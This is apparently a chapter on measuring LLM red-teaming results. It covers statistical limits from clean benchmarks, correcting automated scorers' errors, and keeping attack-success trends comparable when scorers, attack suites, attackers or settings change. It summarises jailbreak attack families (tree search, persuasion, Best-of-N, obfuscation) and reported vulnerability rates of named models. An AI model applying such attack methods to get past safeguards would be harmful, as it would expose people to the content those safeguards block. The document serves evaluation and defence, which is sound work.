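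Sometimes a team has to stop early for practical reasons. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* describes its early stop as "data-dependent", says that the budget played a part, and lists which results the researchers had already seen when they decided to stop. Readers can use these details to judge whether the stopping point might have made the result look better than it should. They couldn't judge this from the final number of attempts alone.

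### When no attack succeeds

The usual formula for a margin of error is unreliable when successes are very rare. For one success in 100 attempts, it gives an interval from −1% to 3%, and for no successes it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of what guardrails contribute to refusals, uses Wilson intervals for this reason. For one success in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%.

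When no attack succeeds, a team can estimate an upper limit on the success rate by mental arithmetic, using the "rule of three" that Hanley and Lippman-Hand described for medical trials in 1983. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. After 520 attempts without a success, a team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174.

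The rule assumes that the results it counts are independent. For the 720 failed attempts to hijack Claude Opus 5, it would give an upper limit of 0.4% on the success rate. But those attempts came from 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If the runs of one scenario always succeed or fail together, the test has only 72 independent results, and the limit is about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test.

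Kaur asks a further question, which is how much a clean result should change somebody's mind. Suppose the true rate of harmful responses is either an elevated value $p_u$ or an acceptable value $p_s$. The likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}$$

compares how probable a clean result is under each. A ratio near 1 means that the result hardly distinguishes them, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

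A test of 520 prompts with no successful attacks does little to distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, but it is quite informative about whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%. In the first case, the result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should afterwards put the chance of the higher one at about 44%. In the second case, the ratio is 0.07, and the chance of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 7%.

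Kaur works out how many clean prompts it takes to shift the odds between a suspected rate and half that rate:

| Suspected rate | Odds fall by half | Odds fall tenfold | Odds fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

If testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a test that finds no failures cannot halve the odds that a model has a suspected failure rate below about 0.0014%. For failures that rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

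With 520 prompts, a clean result and a single harmful response are equally strong evidence when the suspected rate is 0.133%. Below that rate, the single harmful response is stronger evidence. At 0.1%, for example, it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by only 1.3. Above 0.133%, the clean result is stronger evidence, and Kaur calculates that at 1% it is 1.4 times as strong as one harmful response.

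That last figure compares the strength of the evidence, not its direction. A rate of 1% would produce about five harmful responses in 520, and a rate of 0.5% would produce between two and three. Seeing only one is therefore also evidence for the lower rate, though weaker evidence than seeing none.

Kaur presents all this as a reply to the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur accepts most of the criticism behind that view, including that of Chouldechova and colleagues, but argues that a benchmark of ordinary size can still support definite conclusions about common failures. That seems right, but it is only a partial reply, because the calculation covers only prompts like those in the benchmark. Kaur agrees that it sets no limit on harm in real use without a further argument linking benchmark results to real use.

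The rule of three also assumes that the prompts are approximately independent, but benchmark prompts often aren't, because many are variations on a few templates. If none of the 400 attempts on 20 goals had succeeded, the rule would give an upper limit of 0.75%. Since those attempts are equivalent to only about 60 independent ones, a more realistic limit would be about 5%. Even that limit is rough, and Kaur recommends using a statistical model of the dependence instead of this shortcut.

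Kaur extends the argument to fresh campaigns, where a clean result can be much stronger evidence. Suppose a red team would break a weak system in 90% of its campaigns and a strong one in 10%. A single failed campaign divides the odds that the system is weak by nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts at a suspected rate of 0.1%. But if the team would also break the strong system 85% of the time, one failed campaign divides the odds by only 1.5. These rates are invented, and few developers publish data that would let a reader estimate the real ones. To estimate how often it breaks a weak system, a team has to run the same kind of campaign against a system it knows to be weak. A team that tracks its own product may already have one, such as an old version that its red-teamers used to break.

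## Keeping the series comparable when the scorer changes

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the attempts, but not for the scorer's systematic mistakes. If a team replaces its scorer between two tests, those mistakes change, and the reported attack success rate (ASR) can rise even though the system has become harder to attack.

### How scorer errors enter the rate

Two numbers describe a scorer's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it catches. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. If α is the true success rate for single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues show that

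$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose, in an invented case, that retraining halves the true success rate from 20% to 10%. Between the two tests, the team also replaces its scorer, because the old one missed too many successes. With 1,000 attempts on each version, the expected counts are:

| | Old version, old scorer | New version, new scorer |
|---|---|---|
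| TPR and FPR | 0.90 and 0.02 | 0.95 and 0.12 |
| Real successes | 200 | 100 |
| Real successes counted | 180 | 95 |
| Failures wrongly counted | 16 | 108 |
| Reported rate | 19.6% | 20.3% |

The chart shows a slight rise in the attack success rate even though the system is twice as hard to attack. The new scorer misses fewer successes, as the team wanted, but it also produces more false positives. Because most attempts fail, the higher false positive rate adds far more to the total than the higher true positive rate does. Even if no attack succeeded, the reported rate with this scorer would be about 12%.

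The same equation explains why the two equally vulnerable systems in the earlier example had expected ASRs of 46% and 60%. The scorer was equally accurate on both, but its TPR and FPR work out to 76% and 16% on the first system and 90% and 30% on the second.

### Recovering the true rate

If the team knows the scorer's error rates, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

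This gives (0.196 − 0.02)/0.88 = 20% for the old version and (0.203 − 0.12)/0.83 = 10% for the new one. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language models that act as scorers.

The correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because it divides by the difference between them. An error of one percentage point in the ASR becomes 1.2 points in the corrected rate when the difference is 0.83, and five points when it is 0.2. The analysis in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires a nonzero difference. If the two rates are equal, the scorer is as likely to label a failed attack a success as it is a successful one, so no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts.

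The error rates are also estimates. If the team measures the new scorer's FPR of 12% on 100 human-labelled failed attempts, the margin of error is about 6 points. After the correction, this alone puts the true success rate anywhere from 3% to 17%. With 1,000 labelled failures, the range would be about 8% to 12%. Error rates measured on the wrong kind of response can even produce a negative success rate. This would happen with MLCommons's scorer, whose published false positive rate is higher than the unsafe rates it reported.

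### Why an unchanged scorer can still err differently

Keeping the same scorer doesn't guarantee comparable results, because its error rates also depend on the responses it scores, and every new version of the target system produces different responses.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran the same automated attack on two generations of Meta's open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with 520 requests each. One researcher labelled all 1,040 responses by hand, and eight automated scorers judged the same responses. Two of the scorers disagreed about which generation was more vulnerable. The error counts below follow from the study's published figures.

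| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human labels: ASR** | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| **HarmBench classifier: ASR** | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| Real successes caught | 17 of 22 | 10 of 26 |
| Failures wrongly counted | 6 of 498 | 0 of 494 |
| **OpenAI Moderation: ASR** | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Real successes caught | 7 of 22 | 6 of 26 |
| Failures wrongly counted | 11 of 498 | 34 of 494 |

By the human labels, the success rate hardly changed between the older model and the newer one. But a team that had kept the HarmBench classifier as its fixed scorer would have reported that the rate fell by more than half, while a team that had kept OpenAI's moderation tool would have reported that it more than doubled.

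The mistakes have understandable causes. Of the 16 successes on Llama 3 that the HarmBench classifier missed, 14 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. Of the 34 failures that the moderation tool counted on Llama 3, 32 contained standard refusal phrases, and most answered requests about making bombs or other weapons. The tool reads only the response, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. So a developer who trains a model to explain its refusals more fully could raise the measured success rate without making the model any weaker. (The labels come from a single person, and the HarmBench classifier's gap between the models isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.)

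Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive safe way of responding that two scorers often marked as harmful, a mistake they rarely made on other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites studies for the finding that small changes in style can make scorers miss many more harmful answers. One of these is *Know Thy Judge* (2025), which tested four safety scorers on answers in different styles.

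*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four scorers on responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the scorers did only slightly better than guessing, and their accuracy depended on the combination of model and attack. On responses to undisguised requests, for example, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

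The title overstates how bad scorers are in ordinary use. People labelled only responses that another scorer had flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that almost any scorer gets right. The study also can't show how many successful attacks that scorer missed. But its evidence that error rates shift between models holds even if the average error rate isn't typical.

So a team can't measure a scorer's error rates on one model and apply them to all later models. If it used the error rates from Llama 2 to correct the HarmBench classifier's result for Llama 3, it would get 0.9%, which is further from the human figure of 5.0% than the uncorrected 1.9%.

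*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can make a comparison less accurate, though its example uses exam questions instead of attacks. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one scorer, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference. Mistral Large was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a difference between TPR and FPR of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

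Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. The PPI++ method starts from the human-labelled results and uses the scorer only to adjust them, giving it less weight the worse it is. Its estimate of the gap had the right direction but was 14.9 points, about three times too large. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when the scorer is this poor, instead of choosing whichever estimate looks best.

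### The Gemma study, before and after

In the cases so far, the success criterion stayed the same and only the scorer's mistakes varied. A team can also change the criterion itself, as happened in a study of four generations of Google's Gemma models. In *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, Mitra (2026) ran an automated search for attacks on each generation three times, with different random seeds, then replayed the attacks on the other generations. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rated whether each response was a refusal, whether it was harmful and whether it was relevant.

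The first version of the paper counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success. A revised version required harmful content as well. (The low transfer rates quoted earlier for Gemma come from the revision.)

| Average success rate | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version: any non-refusal | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Revision: harmful content | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |

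The first version of the paper gave a figure of 59.4% for Gemma 1. According to the revision, counting non-refusals had overstated harmful success two to three times. Comparing the revised figure for Gemma 3 (33.7%) with the original figure for Gemma 4 (33.9%) would make the two models look equally vulnerable, although each version shows a fall of at least half from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4.

The ordering stayed the same under both criteria. Gemma 3 was weaker than both its predecessor and its successor, and in the revision this held for every seed.

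The findings about transfer mostly did not hold up in the revision. Attacks found on other generations succeeded against Gemma 3 in 44–46% of replays in the first version, but in 4.5–6.7% in the revision. Gemma 4 still resists replayed attacks best, but attacks no longer appear to carry over easily from one generation to another. The first version also reported that about half of all replayed attacks worked on Gemma 1, and presented this as a sign that newer attacks uncover old weaknesses. In the revision, no pair of generations has a transfer rate above 7.9%.

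The old criterion overstated transfer by a factor of 6 to 16, apparently because replayed attacks often got answers that were not harmful. It overstated success on the model that the search had targeted much less, so no single conversion factor could have turned the old results into the new ones.

Mitra also withdrew a claim that the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 was statistically significant. The first version gave a *p*-value of 0.030, while the revision says that three seeds can't establish significance. The withdrawal is unrelated to the change of criterion, because with three runs per model the permutation test described earlier can't produce a *p*-value below 0.10, however the runs are scored.

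The new criterion is closer to what people care about, but harder to apply. When a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, rejudged 52 of the responses, it agreed with the small one about refusals 96.2% of the time. They agreed only weakly about whether a response was harmful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The small model had called all the copyright responses in this sample harmful, and the large one called half of them harmful. The ordering of the generations stayed the same when the criterion changed, but nobody has shown that it would with a different scorer.

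### What counts as harm

Confusion between these criteria also appears in other studies. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, of which 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or counted as harmful whatever the scoring model labeled that way. Fourteen papers based their scoring at least partly on refusal phrases, which amounts to the first criterion in the Gemma study.

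Wan and colleagues distinguish between scoring whether the model did what the request asked and scoring whether its output could cause harm. In one of their tests, a request for fake news produced an absurd story about pirates demanding somebody's underwear. Two scorers flagged the story as violent, while two others treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues' own guideline weighs the two criteria by severity. For weapons or hacking, it counts steps towards the goal even if they wouldn't work, but for fake news it requires a plausible harmful consequence.

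The cutoff for counting an attack as successful also affects the results. With one scorer that rated harm from 1 to 5, counting ratings of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as some published studies do, gave 1.3%. A team that raised its cutoff from 3 to 5 between two tests could report that the success rate fell by more than two thirds, even if the responses were identical.

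The correction formula can't convert results from one criterion to another. TPR and FPR describe how well a scorer applies one definition of success, and a new definition changes the quantity being measured. If the old criterion was "any non-refusal" and the new one is "harmful content", the team has to judge the old responses again.

### Changing the scorer without losing the series

The easiest protection is to **freeze the scorer, its cutoff and the rubric**, which is the written rules for what counts as a success. A scorer built on a model with downloadable weights is easier to freeze, because no supplier can change or withdraw it. The rubric should include rules for partial answers, obvious jokes and instructions that wouldn't work. Wan and colleagues wrote their rubric after a trial round of labelling and fixed it before the real one. That order seems sensible, because some difficult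 cases only become visible once labelling starts.

The team also needs **a human-labelled sample from every version**, because a frozen scorer can still err differently on new responses. The sample has to include attempts that the scorer counted as failures, or the team will never see the successes it missed. In the invented example, the new scorer counted 203 of 1,000 attempts as successes. Suppose people label 100 of those, picked at random, and 100 of the remaining 797. They find 47 real successes in the first group and one in the second. The estimated true rate is then

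$$0.203\times\frac{47}{100}+0.797\times\frac{1}{100}\approx 10.3\%.$$

This calculation doesn't need TPR or FPR, and it uses the labels efficiently. The 100 labels on counted successes leave an uncertainty of about 2 points, compared with 7 points from estimating the FPR on 100 failures. The estimate is still least reliable for missed successes. Even if the second group had contained none, the rule of three would allow missed successes to add as much as 2.4 points.

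Labelers should not know which version produced a response or what the scorer decided. They also need to know the subject. Wan and colleagues found that somebody who can tell whether a piece of code would work may be unable to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false. A vote among several automated scorers is not a reliable substitute for human labels, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which scorers agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Disagreement between scorers is a good reason to look at a response, but responses on which they agree may need checking too.

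When the team has to replace its scorer, it can rescore the stored transcripts from earlier tests with the new one. Existing human labels remain useful as long as the rubric hasn't changed, because they describe the responses rather than the scorer. As Fiedler notes, the team only has to run the new scorer on the same labelled examples to learn its error rates.

Rescoring also provides **a bridge run**, in which both scorers judge the same target system. If the team no longer has the transcripts, it has to attack the old version again while that version is still available. In the invented example, a full bridge would give these expected rates:

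| | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 19.6% | 28.6% |
| New version | 10.8% | 20.3% |

Either scorer, applied to both versions, shows a fall of more than 8 points. The apparent rise came from scoring the old version with the old scorer and the new version with the new scorer.

The new scorer's rate is 9 points higher than the old scorer's on the old version and 9.5 points higher on the new one, so subtracting 9 points from the new version's result continues the old line fairly well. The same correction may not work for later versions, because the gap depends on the true success rate and on how each scorer handles that version's responses. In the Llama comparison, OpenAI's moderation tool was about 1 point below the HarmBench classifier on the older model and almost 6 points above it on the newer one.

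Marking the break in the chart is safer. The old and new scorers get separate lines that overlap for at least one version, labeled with each scorer's name and the date of the change. If the team has rescored its whole history, it can extend the new line back to the beginning, but it should keep the old figures visible. Otherwise, readers who remember a published 19.6% will find 28.6% in its place without an explanation.

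### Searches that the old scorer steered

Rescoring works best for fixed lists of attacks, where the scorer has no influence on what the team tries. In a search, the attacker also uses the scorer's verdicts to choose which attacks to develop further and when to stop. Rescoring a search can correct the verdicts, but the results will still lack any attacks the attacker would have tried only with the new scorer.

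Suppose an automated attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 60 goals and stopped as soon as the scorer reported a success. The old scorer counted 30 goals as reached. The new scorer rejects eight of those successes, which leaves 22. But the attacker stopped early on those eight goals, some perhaps after three or four attempts, and might have reached them with the attempts it had left. The correct count for the old version of the system is therefore between 22 and 30, even if the new scorer never makes a mistake. If a campaign guided by the new scorer reaches 25 goals on the new version, the team can't tell whether the system has become easier or harder to attack.

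An attack that searches for high-scoring responses can also select ones the scorer has rated wrongly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined an attack called Best-of-N, which generates up to 10,000 responses to slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the one that a scorer rates most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its scorer-counted successes that people confirmed. With attacks that improve a prompt step by step, human ratings of harm changed little as the search went on.

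The same limit applies to the revised Gemma figures. For each combination of attack strategy, encoding and type of harm, the search kept the attack that the 8B scorer rated highest, so the revised rates still describe attacks selected by that scorer. A search guided by a better scorer might have found more harmful responses from any of the four generations, and the generations might have ranked differently.

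If the old version is still available, the team can resume the search on the eight disputed goals with the new scorer. Otherwise, it can record them as censored, like the unbroken runs in the timing example. For later campaigns, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several counted successes for each goal before treating it as reached. This also gives the team more successes to rescore the next time its scorer changes.

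## Keeping the series comparable when attacks, attackers or settings change

Even with a perfect scorer, a team can produce a misleading trend by changing the proportions of attack types in its suite. For example, it might change the ratio of static attacks, which are fixed prompts, to adaptive attacks, which change in response to the system's replies.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
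| Static attacks | 0 of 300 succeed (0%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |
| Adaptive attacks | 20 of 100 (20%) | 45 of 300 (15%) |
| Whole suite | 20 of 400 (5%) | 45 of 400 (11.25%) |

The total more than doubles because the team has replaced attacks that never work with attacks that sometimes do, even though neither kind works better than before. Most teams will eventually make this change, because they learn little from attacks that always fail.

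### Reporting by family, and reweighting

The simplest remedy is to report each family of attacks on its own line, where a family is a group of attacks that work in a similar way. If the team also wants a single figure, it can apply one fixed mix to both versions:

$$\text{reweighted ASR}=\sum_f w_f\,r_f,$$

where $r_f$ is the success rate of family *f* and $w_f$ is its fixed share. With the old mix (three quarters static), the total falls from 5% to 3.75%. With equal shares, it falls from 10% to 7.5%. Epidemiologists do the same thing when they compare death rates in two countries, one of which has an older population.

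Reweighting removes the false rise, but it doesn't prove that the system improved. The fall from 20% to 15% on adaptive attacks has a margin of error of about 9 points, so there may have been no change.

The team chooses each family's weight, just as it chooses the distribution of goals. If every family moves in the same direction, the weights affect only the size of the change in the total. If some rise and others fall, the weights also determine whether the total goes up or down, so a total published alone would mostly reflect the weights.

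Differences between families can be very large. *Jailbreak Foundry* found success "extremely uneven" across its 30 attack methods even on newer models, although every method worked at least half the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo. It warns that a single robustness score can hide large pockets of vulnerability. Small changes in what an average includes also matter. With the scorer that looks for refusal phrases, Nguyen and colleagues got an average of 68.3% over eight attacks, and 62.1% when they included plain requests as a ninth row.

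Attack families can be too coarse a unit for comparison. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) ran attack families under many settings and found that the most successful setting failed on some prompts where others succeeded. A developer who fixes only what that setting exposed would leave the model vulnerable to those prompts. If a team changes the setting between two tests, its results by family will look comparable when they aren't.

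### Three Anthropic models and two rounds of attacks

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An attacker model applied up to four families of attack to these requests. Tree search tries several rewordings at once and develops the most promising. Iterative refinement revises a prompt after each refusal, while persuasion rewrites the request once without seeing any reply. Static obfuscation applies fixed disguises such as encodings.

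| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |
| Persuasion | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| **Both of the above** | **5.76%** | **2.72%** | **8.19%** |
| Iterative refinement | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | Not run |
| Static obfuscation | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | Not run |

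Each attempt in the tree-search row is a whole search, which may involve many prompts.

The coverage is uneven because a software fault stopped iterative refinement against Fable 5 about halfway through the subcategories, and AI4I dropped it for Fable 5.1 due to the cost. Franco therefore bases the three-way comparison on a matched subset of the tests, in which all three models faced the same requests and families of attack.

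Comparing success rates over all attempts would overstate the difference between the models. Opus 4.8 had 1,315 successes and Fable 5.1 had 1,282, but their rates over all attempts are 2.0% and 8.2%. Fable 5.1 looks four times as vulnerable because only the Opus 4.8 total includes 46,956 static attempts, which almost never succeeded. On the matched subset, Fable 5.1's rate is 1.4 times that of Opus 4.8.

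The matched subset weights tree search and persuasion equally, which is again a choice. It doesn't affect the ranking here, because the three models come in the same order under both attacks. But it largely determines the size of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8, which is 4.6 points under persuasion and only 0.2 points under tree search, where chance could easily produce it.

For child safety, the trend depends on the mix of attacks. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, successful tree searches in this category fell from 76 to 41, while successes by persuasion rose from 1 to 34. The combined success rate barely changed, from 5.15% to 5.02%.

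#### The scoring panel

Five models from five companies checked the apparent successes, and Franco counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of them classified the response as harmful. Because AI4I kept every classification, Franco could recalculate the matched rates for other thresholds.

| Panel members who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
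| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate at every threshold. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 switch order when the threshold changes from two votes to three, so Franco advises stating the threshold with any comparison of the two.

A change of scorer may also have contributed to the reversal. The panel saw only attempts that another scorer had flagged during the attack, and the top row of the table counts nearly all of those. For tree search against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, that scorer was Qwen3.7 Max, and the panel confirmed 54.4% and 59.9% of the attempts it flagged. For tree search against Fable 5.1, the attacker model scored its own attempts, and the panel confirmed 93.8% of those it flagged. If the attacker model flagged fewer doubtful cases, a lenient panel would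 have added fewer successes to Fable 5.1's count. The attacker model may also have missed real successes, which the panel would never have seen.

#### Attempts without a reply

The three models also differed in how often they replied. Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91.0% of matched attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. Franco recalculated the success rates using only the attempts each model answered.

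| Success among answered attempts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 disappears under tree search, but the three models remain far apart under persuasion. Franco concludes that Fable 5 resisted tree search mainly by declining to engage, and that Fable 5.1's weakness to persuasion is a real step backwards.

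That reading is plausible, but leaving out empty responses is misleading if they resulted from blocked attacks. The recalculated rates also cover different requests, because each model answered a different set. Fable 5 may have answered mostly the milder ones. Comparing the models only on requests that both answered would be fairer.

#### The attacker changed too

AI4I tested Fable 5.1 in a later round than Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, after replacing the attacker model, Qwen3-32B, with the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Both attackers were versions modified not to refuse. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is unaffected, but any comparison with Fable 5.1 involves a different attacker as well as a different target.

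Franco offers three reasons to doubt that the new attacker explains the whole rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1:

- A stronger attacker should do better with every family to a similar degree, but the rise was far greater for persuasion than for tree search.
- A stronger attacker shouldn't make any category safer, but child-safety successes under tree search fell by almost half.
- The two attackers are similar in size and belong to the same family of models.

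None of these is conclusive. In the argument about families, Franco puts the tree-search gap among answered attempts at "exactly zero", but the study's rates are 9.74% and 12.07%, and a stronger attacker could explain that difference. The fall in child-safety successes occurred under tree search, where the scorer guiding the search had also changed. A newer model of similar size can also be considerably more capable. Still, successes by persuasion rose from 33 to 597, which is a large increase to attribute to the attacker alone.

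Franco claims only the direction of the change and calls its size uncertain. That seems fair for persuasion but optimistic for tree search.

The new attacker has not been run against Fable 5, a test that Franco says would settle the matter. For persuasion, this would take little effort because each request needs only one prompt. In a random sample of 500 requests, we would expect about 2 successes at Fable 5's old rate and about 38 at Fable 5.1's rate. A result near 2 would show that the models really differ, and one near 38 that the attacker made the difference. For tree search, the rerun would also have to use the new scorer to guide the search. Opus 4.8 would need the same reruns before anyone could properly rank it against Fable 5.1.

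### Linking an old suite to a new one

A team that replaces its whole suite has no matched subset to compare. It can instead do a bridge run, as with scorers, by attacking one model version with both the old and new suites. In this invented series, version 2 is the bridge.

| | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 20% | Not run |
| Version 2 | 10% | 30% |
| Version 3 | Not run | 24% |

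Without the bridge, the team would have only the rates 20%, 10% and 24%, and version 3 would look like the worst of the three. The bridge shows that the new suite's attacks succeed more often against the same version. On the new suite, version 3's rate is 0.8 times version 2's. If the old suite had shown the same proportional fall, version 3's rate on it would have been 0.8 × 10%, or 8.0%.

The team could also link the two suites using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On the new suite, the odds fell from 0.429 to 0.316, a ratio of 0.737. Version 2's odds on the old suite were 0.111. Multiplying these by 0.737 gives 0.082, or a success rate of 7.6%.

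The choice between linking by rates and linking by odds hardly matters here, but it matters more when success rates are higher. If the team works backwards to estimate version 1's result on the new suite, linking by rates gives 60% and linking by odds gives 49%. If version 2 had scored 60% on the new suite instead of 30%, linking by rates would give version 1 an impossible 120%. Linking by odds can't give a result above 100%, so it is safer when attacks often succeed.

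Both calculations assume that a change to the system has the same relative effect on the attacks in both suites, which is often doubtful. If the developers trained version 2 on attacks from the old suite, its 10% reflects that training, and nobody can say what version 3 would have scored on that suite. The 8.0% is a prediction about a test the team never ran and should be labelled as one on the chart.

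If version 1 is still available, the team can check the assumption by running the new suite on it. A result between about 49% and 60% would support the link. A result of 33% would mean that most of the improvement from version 1 to version 2 appeared only on the old suite, and the team should keep the two series separate.

School examiners face the same problem when they change the questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that they usually link two tests through questions that appear in both or through people who sat both. The paper links parts of its own benchmark through the models, because every model answers every question. A red team with one bridge version is like an examiner with only one person who sat both tests, so two or three bridge versions are better. Keeping some old attacks in the new suite also helps, unless developers have trained on them.

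Errors accumulate along the chain. If each suite has 400 independent goals, chance alone could put the linked 8.0% anywhere from about 5.5% to 11.6%, and each new link adds the chance errors of two more tests. Because random errors partly cancel, a chain of four equally uncertain links is about twice as uncertain as one. Systematic errors don't cancel, so if developers always train on the suite in use and each link makes the new version's success rate look 5% lower than it should, the rate will be 23% too low after five links. The team should therefore occasionally run the current suite on the oldest version it still has.

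### How much depends on the attacker's ability

AI4I's change of attacker matters because capable models differ in how well they attack. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, using four attack methods on 50 harmful requests. They measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score, and targets with higher scores were generally harder to break.

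For a given target, the success rate depends on the gap between the two scores. With *a* for the attacker's score and *t* for the target's, both as fractions, the fitted curve is

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR})=k\,[\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)]+b,\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The median curve across targets has *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. It gives these success rates, counting a request as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked:

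| | Attacker scores 60% | Attacker scores 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Target scores 60% | 31% | 49% |
| Target scores 70% | 17% | 31% |

If a team keeps the weaker attacker while its target improves from 60% to 70%, the attack success rate would fall from 31% to 17%, even if nobody had worked on security. That fall is real, but only for an attacker who never improves. If the team upgrades both, it would see 31% each time and might think its work had achieved nothing, although the new version is harder for the old attacker to break. If it upgrades only the attacker, the rate would rise from 31% to 49% even though the target hasn't changed.

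The curve is an average, and individual models can lie far from it. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect the cause was heavy safety training, which also made the Llama 2 models refuse harmless requests. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. So a success rate well below the curve is better evidence of effective security work than a fall in the success rate that the target's general ability could explain.

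MMLU-Pro is only a rough measure of attacking skill. Attackers' success was most closely related to their scores in social sciences such as psychology, and less so to those in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues also point out that training a model specifically to attack others might make it much more dangerous than its general score suggests. Their forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve depends on assigning people an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, which seems a weak basis for predicting what a determined person can do.

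When Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and varied the scorer guiding it, success within 25 attempts hardly changed. But they had a separate scorer judge every response afterwards. AI4I's panel saw only the responses its scorer flagged, so AI4I's change of scorer could still affect its results.

Panfilov and colleagues advise developers to test deployed systems again whenever a much stronger open model appears.

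### The same model under another system prompt

Changing the target's settings can shift the attack success rate as much as changing the attacker can. Cisco showed this by testing Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, show it for ordinary system prompts unrelated to security.

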